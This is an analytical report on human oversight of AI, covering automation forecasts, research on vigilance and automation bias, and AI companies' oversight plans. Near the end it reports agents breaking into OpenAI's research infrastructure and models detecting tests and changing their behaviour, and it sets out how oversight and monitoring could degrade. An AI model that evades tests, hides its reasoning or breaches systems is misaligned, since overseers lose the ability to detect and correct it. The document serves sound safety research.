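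In August 2017, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year and that the technology might be ready by around 2025. Airliners still have two pilots in 2026, but the analysts were forecasting what would be possible, and 54% of people in their survey said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight.

### The forecasts side by side

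| Forecast | Expected human role | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carty, 1910 | An operator keys in every call | Callers dial for themselves | Kept people too long |
| Clarke, 1945 | A crew lives on the relay station | Relay without a crew in 1958 | Kept people too long, but gave them no clear job |
| Licklider, 1960 | Partner to the computer for 10 to 500 years | Partnership still common in 2026 | Right so far, but almost impossible to get wrong |
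| Baker, 1964 | Operators handle the irregular calls | More than four-fifths of the jobs gone by 1984 | Kept people too long |
| Simon, 1965 | None that a machine could not fill by 1985 | Machines fell far short | Too soon on ability, and he expected people to keep working |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Drivers handle city traffic | Taxis without drivers in 2020 | Kept people too long |
| Cowen, 2013 | Perhaps none in a ninety-minute chess game | Teams lost their advantage at about that time | Roughly right |
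| Hinton, 2016 | No new radiologists needed | Record number of training places in 2025 | Removed people too soon |
| Kasparov, 2017 | Chess player improves on the best program | Advantage gone or nearly gone | Probably kept people too long |
| UBS, 2017 | Possibly no pilots by about 2025 | Two pilots in 2026 | Removed people too soon |

Five of the forecasters in the table expected people to keep their role longer than they did, and three, if Simon counts, expected people to lose it sooner than they did. Adding the 1964 committee, Rifkin, Hammer and Rackham would put the second group in the majority. The totals depend on who is included, and the table is not a random sample.

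### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

One remedy is to grade every item on a complete list of forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright judged that fewer than half of the forecasts were both good and timely, but that about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct. One of the hundred was the general use of automation in management and production. That forecast could come true whether or not managers were replaced, so a high score on such forecasts is weak evidence about human roles.

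The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report's own graders counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly correct prediction counts as half.

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly concerned how capable it would become. The research group Epoch AI compared survey forecasts with results on standard tests in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

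Forecasts that ran into 2026 did worse. Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

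None of these assessments isolates errors about what people would still be doing. Todd's results give planners a reason to expect AI to advance faster than most forecasters predicted, but capability alone doesn't determine the human role. A hospital may keep radiologists after software learns to read scans, while Michigan let MIDAS accuse people of fraud without human review even though its accusations were usually wrong. Someone who had forecast MIDAS's accuracy perfectly would still have got the human role wrong if they had assumed that the state would keep people as long as it needed them.

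To score these forecasts usefully, we would need questions about the operator's role, such as "In 2030, will a pharmacist have to approve each prescription that a machine fills in this state?" Forecasters could give probabilities, and anyone could check the answer in the regulations and then in the pharmacies, where practice may differ from the rules.

### The cases that nobody retells

Histories of automation usually cover work that machines took over, because there is little to tell about work that people kept doing. Suppose that in 1960 forecasters expected people to keep their roles in 100 occupations and were right about 80 of them. A historian who picks five case studies from the other 20 will find that all five forecasts failed. The forecasters' true error rate was 20%, but the historian can't determine that from the five cases, even by studying them carefully.

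The telephone, cockpit and stock exchange histories have this problem, although airliners did keep two pilots. Premature forecasts that people would no longer be needed are selected in a similar way, because a confident prediction that fails within ten years makes a good anecdote. Correct but unexciting forecasts tend to be left out altogether. In the same 2017 conversation, Kasparov predicted that supermarkets would still need some people to supervise the machines and deal with frustrated customers. He has been right so far, but hardly anyone quotes that prediction.

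The economist James Bessen went through the full list of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. His count is a useful correction to the case histories, but it treats an occupation as lost only if it disappeared entirely. Telephone operators therefore count as survivors, even though nearly all of them had gone. An occupation can also survive in name after its checking work has moved to software.

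A fair sample for AI oversight would start with jobs that consisted largely of checking at a fixed date, say 1970, regardless of what happened to them later. It would include flight engineers, proofreaders, ticket inspectors, bank tellers and factory quality inspectors, but also air traffic controllers, pharmacists, nuclear plant operators, anaesthetists and auditors, who all still make checks. It would also include mortgage underwriters, who decide whether to approve a loan. Their work closely resembles approving or rejecting what an AI proposes, and Levy and Murnane described it as almost entirely computerised by 2004.

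For each job, researchers would record what people forecast in 1970 and whether a person still had to approve the work in, for example, 1990 and 2020. Without fixed dates, nobody can refute a forecast that the person will be removed, because its defenders can always say that it hasn't happened yet, as Hinton more or less did.

### What survives

In these cases, some capable people predicted that human operators would keep their role longer than they did, and others equally capable predicted that operators would lose it sooner than they did. The cases do not establish that forecasters usually overestimate how long operators will remain.

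A weaker pattern fits most of the table. Forecasters who overestimated how long people would keep doing the work were mostly writing about a particular task, such as connecting a call, turning left or choosing a chess move, while those who underestimated it were mostly writing about a whole job or all jobs at once. Clarke's crew doesn't fit because they had no clear task, and Baker fits only loosely because her operators had several. With ten hand-picked forecasts, the pattern could easily be an accident. The sample of checking jobs would be a good test of it.

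If this holds, the way an oversight plan describes the person's part matters. "A person approves each action" describes a single task, like the left turn. The job is more like the radiologist's if the person is a safety officer who investigates incidents, questions the developers, decides what the AI may be used for and answers for the result. That officer could still have a job after software had taken over all of the approvals and other checks.

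## Laboratory and clinical studies of people who monitor machines

Most plans for AI oversight depend on people being able to check the AI's work. Psychologists have tested this kind of ability since the Second World War, first in people who watched a dial and later in people who worked beside a computer that was usually right. The results are discouraging for one common arrangement in which a person watches a reliable machine and steps in when it fails.

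### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared on the screen as small blips. *Workload Transition*, a report from the US National Academies, describes how the airmen, though trained and motivated, missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

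In a test Norman Mackworth published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the watcher had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour's rest. On the two-hour watch, people missed about one skip in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that.

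Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. The watchers had nothing else to do, so distraction by other work can't explain it. They still caught about 70% of the skips at the end of two hours, and a checker that good is worth having, though not as the only safeguard. But Mackworth's pointer skipped every couple of minutes, while a real machine may go months between failures.

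### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used Mackworth's result in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the best-known argument against leaving people to supervise machines. She was writing about chemical plants and cockpits where a computer ran the process and an operator dealt with whatever went wrong.

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator gets the tasks left over, which may have little to do with one another.
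2. The leftover work consists mainly of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
4. The operator also needs a current picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get one, but a monitor who must act at once has no time for that.
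5. The operator takes over when conditions are abnormal, and so needs more skill than usual.
6. Watching is no easier. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
7. The owner installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. The operator therefore can't check each decision as the computer makes it, only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why it should overrule the computer.

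She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because they rarely give operators anything to do.

The sixth step goes further than Mackworth's result, since his watchers got worse without becoming useless. The seventh matters most for AI. It assumes that checking a decision takes about as much ability as making it, a requirement that debate and other scalable oversight methods are meant to avoid. The effect described in the third step may take years to appear. Bainbridge noted that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand and relied on skills that their successors would never acquire.

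Bainbridge nevertheless expected substantial human involvement to continue. She gave two reasons, neither of which requires people to be good at checking: some tasks would not be worth the cost of automating, and the public would not accept dangerous systems with no people in them.

Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and concluded that the ironies remained, even though technology had become faster and more reliable. In July 2026, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* made much the same argument about AI. Both restate Bainbridge's reasoning more than they test it, so the experiments are better evidence.

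### Why steady reliability makes people worse monitors

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

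After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. In a second experiment, people only had to monitor the system, without the steering and fuel tasks, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

The likely explanation is that people ration their attention. Each look at the gauges takes time from steering. If the automatic system keeps behaving the same way, people learn nothing new from looking, so they look less often. A system that changes every ten minutes keeps surprising them. But this can't be a purely sensible calculation, because some people in the constant group had a system that was constantly bad, and they had good reason to keep looking.

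### Following a computer against the gauges

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what is evidently the same study. Eighty students did a simulated flying task for just over an hour, keeping a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

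| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | – |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a published study in which students with a computer aid followed about 65% of its wrong instructions and missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid.

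Yet the aid improved the total score. Subtracting the first row of the table from the last shows that students with the aid got 5.6 of the 12 faulty events right, while students without it got 11.8. The aid therefore gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about 6 on faulty ones. On those figures, it does more harm than good if a mistake on a faulty event is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as one on an ordinary event. If only 1% of events were faulty and people behaved the same way, that threshold would rise to about 24. These ratios are rough, partly because any response counted on the silent events, even a wrong one. But they show how an operator can reasonably prefer an automated system even if it makes staff much worse at catching the system's failures.

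On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain the result. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today reports that the researchers compared the effect to *social loafing*, people's habit of making less effort when others share a job.

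### Whether the combination beats either alone

A person who misses some of a machine's mistakes may still improve on the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

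The pooled experiments produced 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
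| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative work could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between creative work and decisions was statistically significant.

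Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and people using the AI scored 69%. People scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, and people using the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case for oversight designs that rely on either.

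These systems were earlier and mostly much weaker than those of 2026. If the pattern holds, better AI will make the result worse for human checkers, because more tasks will move into the bottom row. Results also varied widely between experiments, and comparing a combination with whichever partner scored higher is a strict test. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a few good answers may still be worth having if he stops one disaster, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

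More recent work suggests a better way to combine people and machines. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because people and machines made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. The study combined separate diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a machine. But this method requires each doctor to work through the whole case, which nobody could do for contracts thousands of pages long.

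### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

The best-known clinical evidence for Bainbridge's third step comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

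Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial that turned it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

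The study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have them less often. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). This is somewhat reassuring because these are the most dangerous growths, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion.

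Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors with decades of experience probably didn't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggested that regular use of AI can leave doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it, which would be closer to complacency than to lost skill.

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian study that found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

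| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, largely because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the last 476 examinations. Adjusting for differences between doctors leaves almost no change. The experienced doctors' rate did not improve with AI or fall measurably when they no longer had it.

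The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Pedersen and colleagues estimated that experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian data are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, but they are compatible with a smaller fall. They would also not show a decline in spotting growths under 5 mm. The Norwegian study deserves somewhat more weight because it was planned in advance to answer this question, but it included only six experienced doctors.

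Using AI in colonoscopy may cause a lasting loss of skill, but this has not been proven. Learning with AI from the start may even help doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors.

### What helps, and how much

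Organisations tend to respond to poor monitoring with training or new procedures, but Alberdi et al. (2009) point out that these don't address all the causes. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the flying task, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. Some also heard about automation bias and how to avoid it. Those who heard about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those with the ordinary training. Ordering people to check made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction.

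None of this reduced the number of events students missed when the aid was silent. A later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

Adding a second person didn't help either. Pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone, although the "co-pilots" also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding another reviewer may therefore not fix weak review. The students had no practice working as a crew, so a trained copilot might still help.

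To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular work without AI for the same reason. But in the Polish study, the doctors still did about 47% of the examinations without AI after it was introduced, which is far more practice than most employers would pay for. If the fall in detection was real and AI caused it, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

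Changing the monitor's workload looks more promising. People in the 1993 simulator study caught failures well when monitoring was their only task, so an employer could stop giving monitors other work. But Mackworth's watchers also had only one task and still got worse, which suggests that watches should be short as well. Another proposal is adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, describe it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting its drawbacks. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people did better by hand when controlling a single process, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This supports giving people help when they are busy and leaving them some of the work when they aren't.

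A supervisor can also plant known errors that a checker ought to catch. Varying reliability improved monitoring in the simulator, so occasional visible errors might keep people alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. She described a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Telling people afterwards which errors were planted might preserve their trust, but the evidence that planted errors improve attention is indirect.

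The more certain use of planted errors is to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the employer knows that the reviewer's detection rate for errors of that kind is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. Without planted errors, the employer can't tell whether a reviewer who approves everything is checking work that has no errors or has stopped reading it.

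Selective alerts have the strongest evidence of benefit, but they also have a well-documented drawback. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI alerts raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, though the experienced Norwegian doctors saw no such gain. Skitka's aid, also an alert system, raised students' total scores but made them far more likely to miss whatever it didn't flag. Alerts therefore suit faults that designers can list in advance, as they could for aircraft engines. People still have to look for other faults when no alert has sounded, and having alerts makes them less likely to do so.

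### From students to professionals

The students in Skitka's study took part for course credit, and missing a gauge put no one in danger. A professional has more training, knows the machine and may lose a licence over a mistake, which could all improve checking. But the students' aid failed on 12 of every 100 events, while a professional may wait months for a failure, and rarer failures probably make checking worse. An hour-long experiment can't show which effect is larger.

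Experiments on professional pilots suggest that expertise doesn't reliably stop people from acting on a machine's false warning. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify a shutdown.

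In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If so, making someone answerable for an AI system won't by itself make that person check it better. Pilots also tended to remember seeing signs that confirmed the automation's message when those signs had not been there, so a reviewer's sincere account of having checked something is weak evidence that they did.

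Simulators leave out much of what protects real workplaces, such as colleagues who know each other's habits and employers who change procedures after a near miss. They also make errors easier to notice. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges they knew were always right, while people who review an AI's work often have to work out the right answer themselves before they can tell that the machine's is wrong.

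## What written oversight plans and laws assign to humans

Few current plans for AI oversight rely on a person checking everything an AI does. The 2018 proposals already left most of the judging to models trained on human verdicts. In newer plans, people mostly write the rules, decide a few important cases and stop the system if something goes wrong. The planners are therefore less naive than the comparison with telephone operators suggests. But they say much less about whether people will be able to do the remaining jobs, and the experiments on monitoring give some reason to doubt it.

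Very different oversight plans and laws are comparable on four points: where the human fits in the oversight process, how able and how fast that person must be, whether the planners argue that people will be good enough, and what happens if they aren't.

### The founding proposals, 2018 to 2023

In debate, a person is the final judge. The method assumes that people can judge well, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei explicitly left as an open question. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested testing this by having people play the debaters as well as the judge, before machines could argue well enough to take part. If ordinary judges did badly, researchers could try to select or train better ones.

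Iterated amplification depends on how well a person can break up a hard question. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a model to imitate the person doing this, so that the model could supply most of the training. Their experiments used an algorithm in place of the person, so the results don't show whether people can break up hard questions.

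In *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues based recursive reward modelling on the claim that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They noted that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as giving one, though they thought an explanation from the AI would help. Bainbridge's argument about operators weighs against the claim that evaluation is easier.

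By 2022, Anthropic had developed a method, Constitutional AI, that trained a model to be harmless without human labels for harmful answers. People wrote a list of principles, and a model compared answers against it. Human raters still judged how helpful the answers were.

OpenAI announced the most ambitious of these plans in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led it, accepted that people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. They proposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would then align its successors. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured and set a four-year deadline. A year earlier, the company had said that its researchers would increasingly review alignment research by AI instead of producing their own, because reviewing was substantially easier. In case the review failed, Leike and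 Sutskever planned to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods detected them. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both had left.

All of these plans need people to give sound verdicts early on or in simplified cases, and then use machines to extend those verdicts, rather than having a person approve every action indefinitely. If the human verdicts are wrong, the machines will extend the mistakes too.

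### Google DeepMind and the argument from values

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that AI will keep improving past human ability and may speed up its own development. Its standard for amplified oversight is the verdict a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had as long as they needed to think about them. This person is hypothetical, and debates, critiques and other assistance are supposed to bring a real person's verdict as close to that standard as possible.

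The plan has a second line of defence in case this fails. Developers are to treat the model like an employee who might be untrustworthy, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. An AI monitor can do most of the monitoring and pass suspicious cases to people. They handle the exceptions, much as Baker's telephone operators did, but the plan doesn't rely on them alone.

Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, argue for keeping people involved as AI improves. One reason is that people and AI make different mistakes, as in their fact-checking experiment. That advantage could disappear, as it did in chess. Another argument doesn't depend on people being better at anything. Human values change, and something is a human value only if people hold it. An AI may become good at predicting what people would want, but in a completely new situation someone would still have to ask them.

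They suggest that carefully chosen people do this, since a random group might not do it well on the spot. These people would answer questions and deliberate. An AI would then draft a set of principles, people would criticise the draft, and the AI would point out inconsistencies.

A reader of their announcement raised the good objection that a committee is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict and act on the prediction. If the prediction is accurate, the meeting adds nothing, and a real committee is easier to manipulate. But someone has to check that the predictions are accurate, and the obvious way is to keep asking real committees about at least a sample of cases. The argument from values therefore supports a lasting role for humans as a source of values and a check on predictions of them, but it gives no reason to think a person will read the contract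 that is thousands of pages long.

### What OpenAI leaves people to do

OpenAI has revived the idea of an automated researcher, with wider duties. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a goal of having, by March 2028, an AI that does research on both capabilities and alignment "under human supervision". The company reports that, for now, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

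This seems accurate as a description of 2026. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Agents also needed help with longer work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

It is less clear what people would still do in 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system would take over part of the first job on OpenAI's list, although people might still choose the broad direction. "Under human supervision" could then mean anything from discussing results daily to deciding each quarter whether to continue.

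Time for human review is already short. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Researchers who did nothing but review would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that work may not need review, but an agent can also produce far more in an hour than a person can.

Early research on scalable oversight focused on AI output too difficult for people to understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that volume is the more urgent problem, because it may overwhelm people long before difficulty does. The paper quotes a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Approval by someone who hasn't understood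 the work would satisfy the wording of that rule but not its purpose.

Automation could also leave fewer people able to understand it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that companies may employ fewer human researchers, and that those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge of the code they need to spot errors. That loss would be Bainbridge's problem of fading skill, affecting the people OpenAI expects to judge its results.

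OpenAI says it will slow or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. It acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without needing people. People did stop work in one recent case. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which it trained models, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, though some other work continued.

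The episode shows that people at OpenAI could still interrupt training and were willing to, but they acted after the agents had broken in. OpenAI also restricted its Astra model further in August, but researchers put most of the freed computing power to other uses. The computing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. Because the other models already used about three times as much, that rise made up for roughly 85% of the fall. OpenAI concludes that anyone who wants to slow AI development has to consider where the freed computing power goes.

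### Rules that tell the model to accept control

Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules require the models to leave people in charge, whether or not people are good at the job.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the best developed of the written oversight plans. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those rules, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

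*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the October 2026 changes to the Spec. Under the Spec, a model must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, keep its actions legible, and report signs that oversight has been compromised. It may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. It also may not act on its prediction of what a committee would decide. A model may warn a user that they will probably regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of their later decision as one they have already made. The same rule applies to predicted instructions from OpenAI.

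This reserves a decision for people because of their authority, so it could remain in place even after they lose any advantage in ability. But having authority over an agent isn't the same as overseeing it, since a user can give it orders without understanding what it is doing. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticises OpenAI, among others, for suggesting that a human in the loop is enough. It argues that users can oversee agents only if builders deliberately design ways for them to do so, and that the work is hard even then.

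Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Like the Model Spec, the draft sets requirements that a model could meet perfectly while the person in control paid no attention.

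Anthropic, by contrast, presents its requirement as provisional. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic reasons that training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing, and that nobody can yet verify a model's values well enough to let it overrule people. It expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows. It wants oversight in case Claude's values turn out to be bad, and hopes those values will prevent the worst outcomes if oversight fails.

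That is a better argument for a human check than the supposed superiority of human judgement, but it does not show that people will notice when a model needs correcting. All three sets of rules also depend on successful training. A model that has learned to evade oversight is the least likely to report the evasion, so somebody needs an independent way to detect it.

### The ways oversight could fail

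*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations. The researchers define oversight as the ability to detect unwanted behaviour or properties, whether by testing a model before release, monitoring it in use or investigating an incident. They note that this is less demanding than scalable oversight.

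The experts found more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The most useful evidence at present is a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working on a problem. For example, an agent that deletes a log file may be tidying up or hiding something, and its chain of thought may show which. That evidence would disappear if developers moved to models that reason in internal states with no readable text. The experts disagreed about whether this will happen.

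Tests before release are also losing value, because models increasingly detect them and change their behaviour. Future models might store memories in a form people can't read, or keep learning after release, so the model in use would differ from the one that passed the tests. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity directly, and developers already use simple versions of this in some products, but more advanced methods are not ready to replace what might be lost.

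Nearly all of this concerns the AI systems rather than the people who watch them. Other AI systems are doing more and more of the reading. If a model stopped reasoning in readable text, the most attentive expert would lose as much as the most tired one. The earlier experiments found that people miss visible errors, and Taylor and colleagues give reasons to expect that fewer errors will be visible, so a plan has to deal with both problems.

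Their ratings are expert judgements. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem becomes as severe as stated before AI research is fully automated, and the ratings don't cover substantially superhuman systems. If OpenAI comes close to its 2028 target, the ratings could cover only a short period. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. But it warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties these methods need, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track and report changes in these properties, design systems to preserve oversight, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks.

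The problem grows when agents deal with one another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that oversight could become saturated before people can step in. They distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the last two, an organisation can stop its own agents, but this may not stop the process they started, just as trading continued elsewhere when the New York Stock Exchange suspended its market in 2015.

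### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies, met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus suggests that planners no longer expect humans to approve every action. Its companion report on AI agents states that such approval becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex series of actions.

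The companion report recommends human checkpoints at defined places, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between checkpoints, people can watch, review actions in batches or use AI to help. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. If an agent proves reliable, the organisation using it can relax the approval requirements, which the report calls graduated autonomy.

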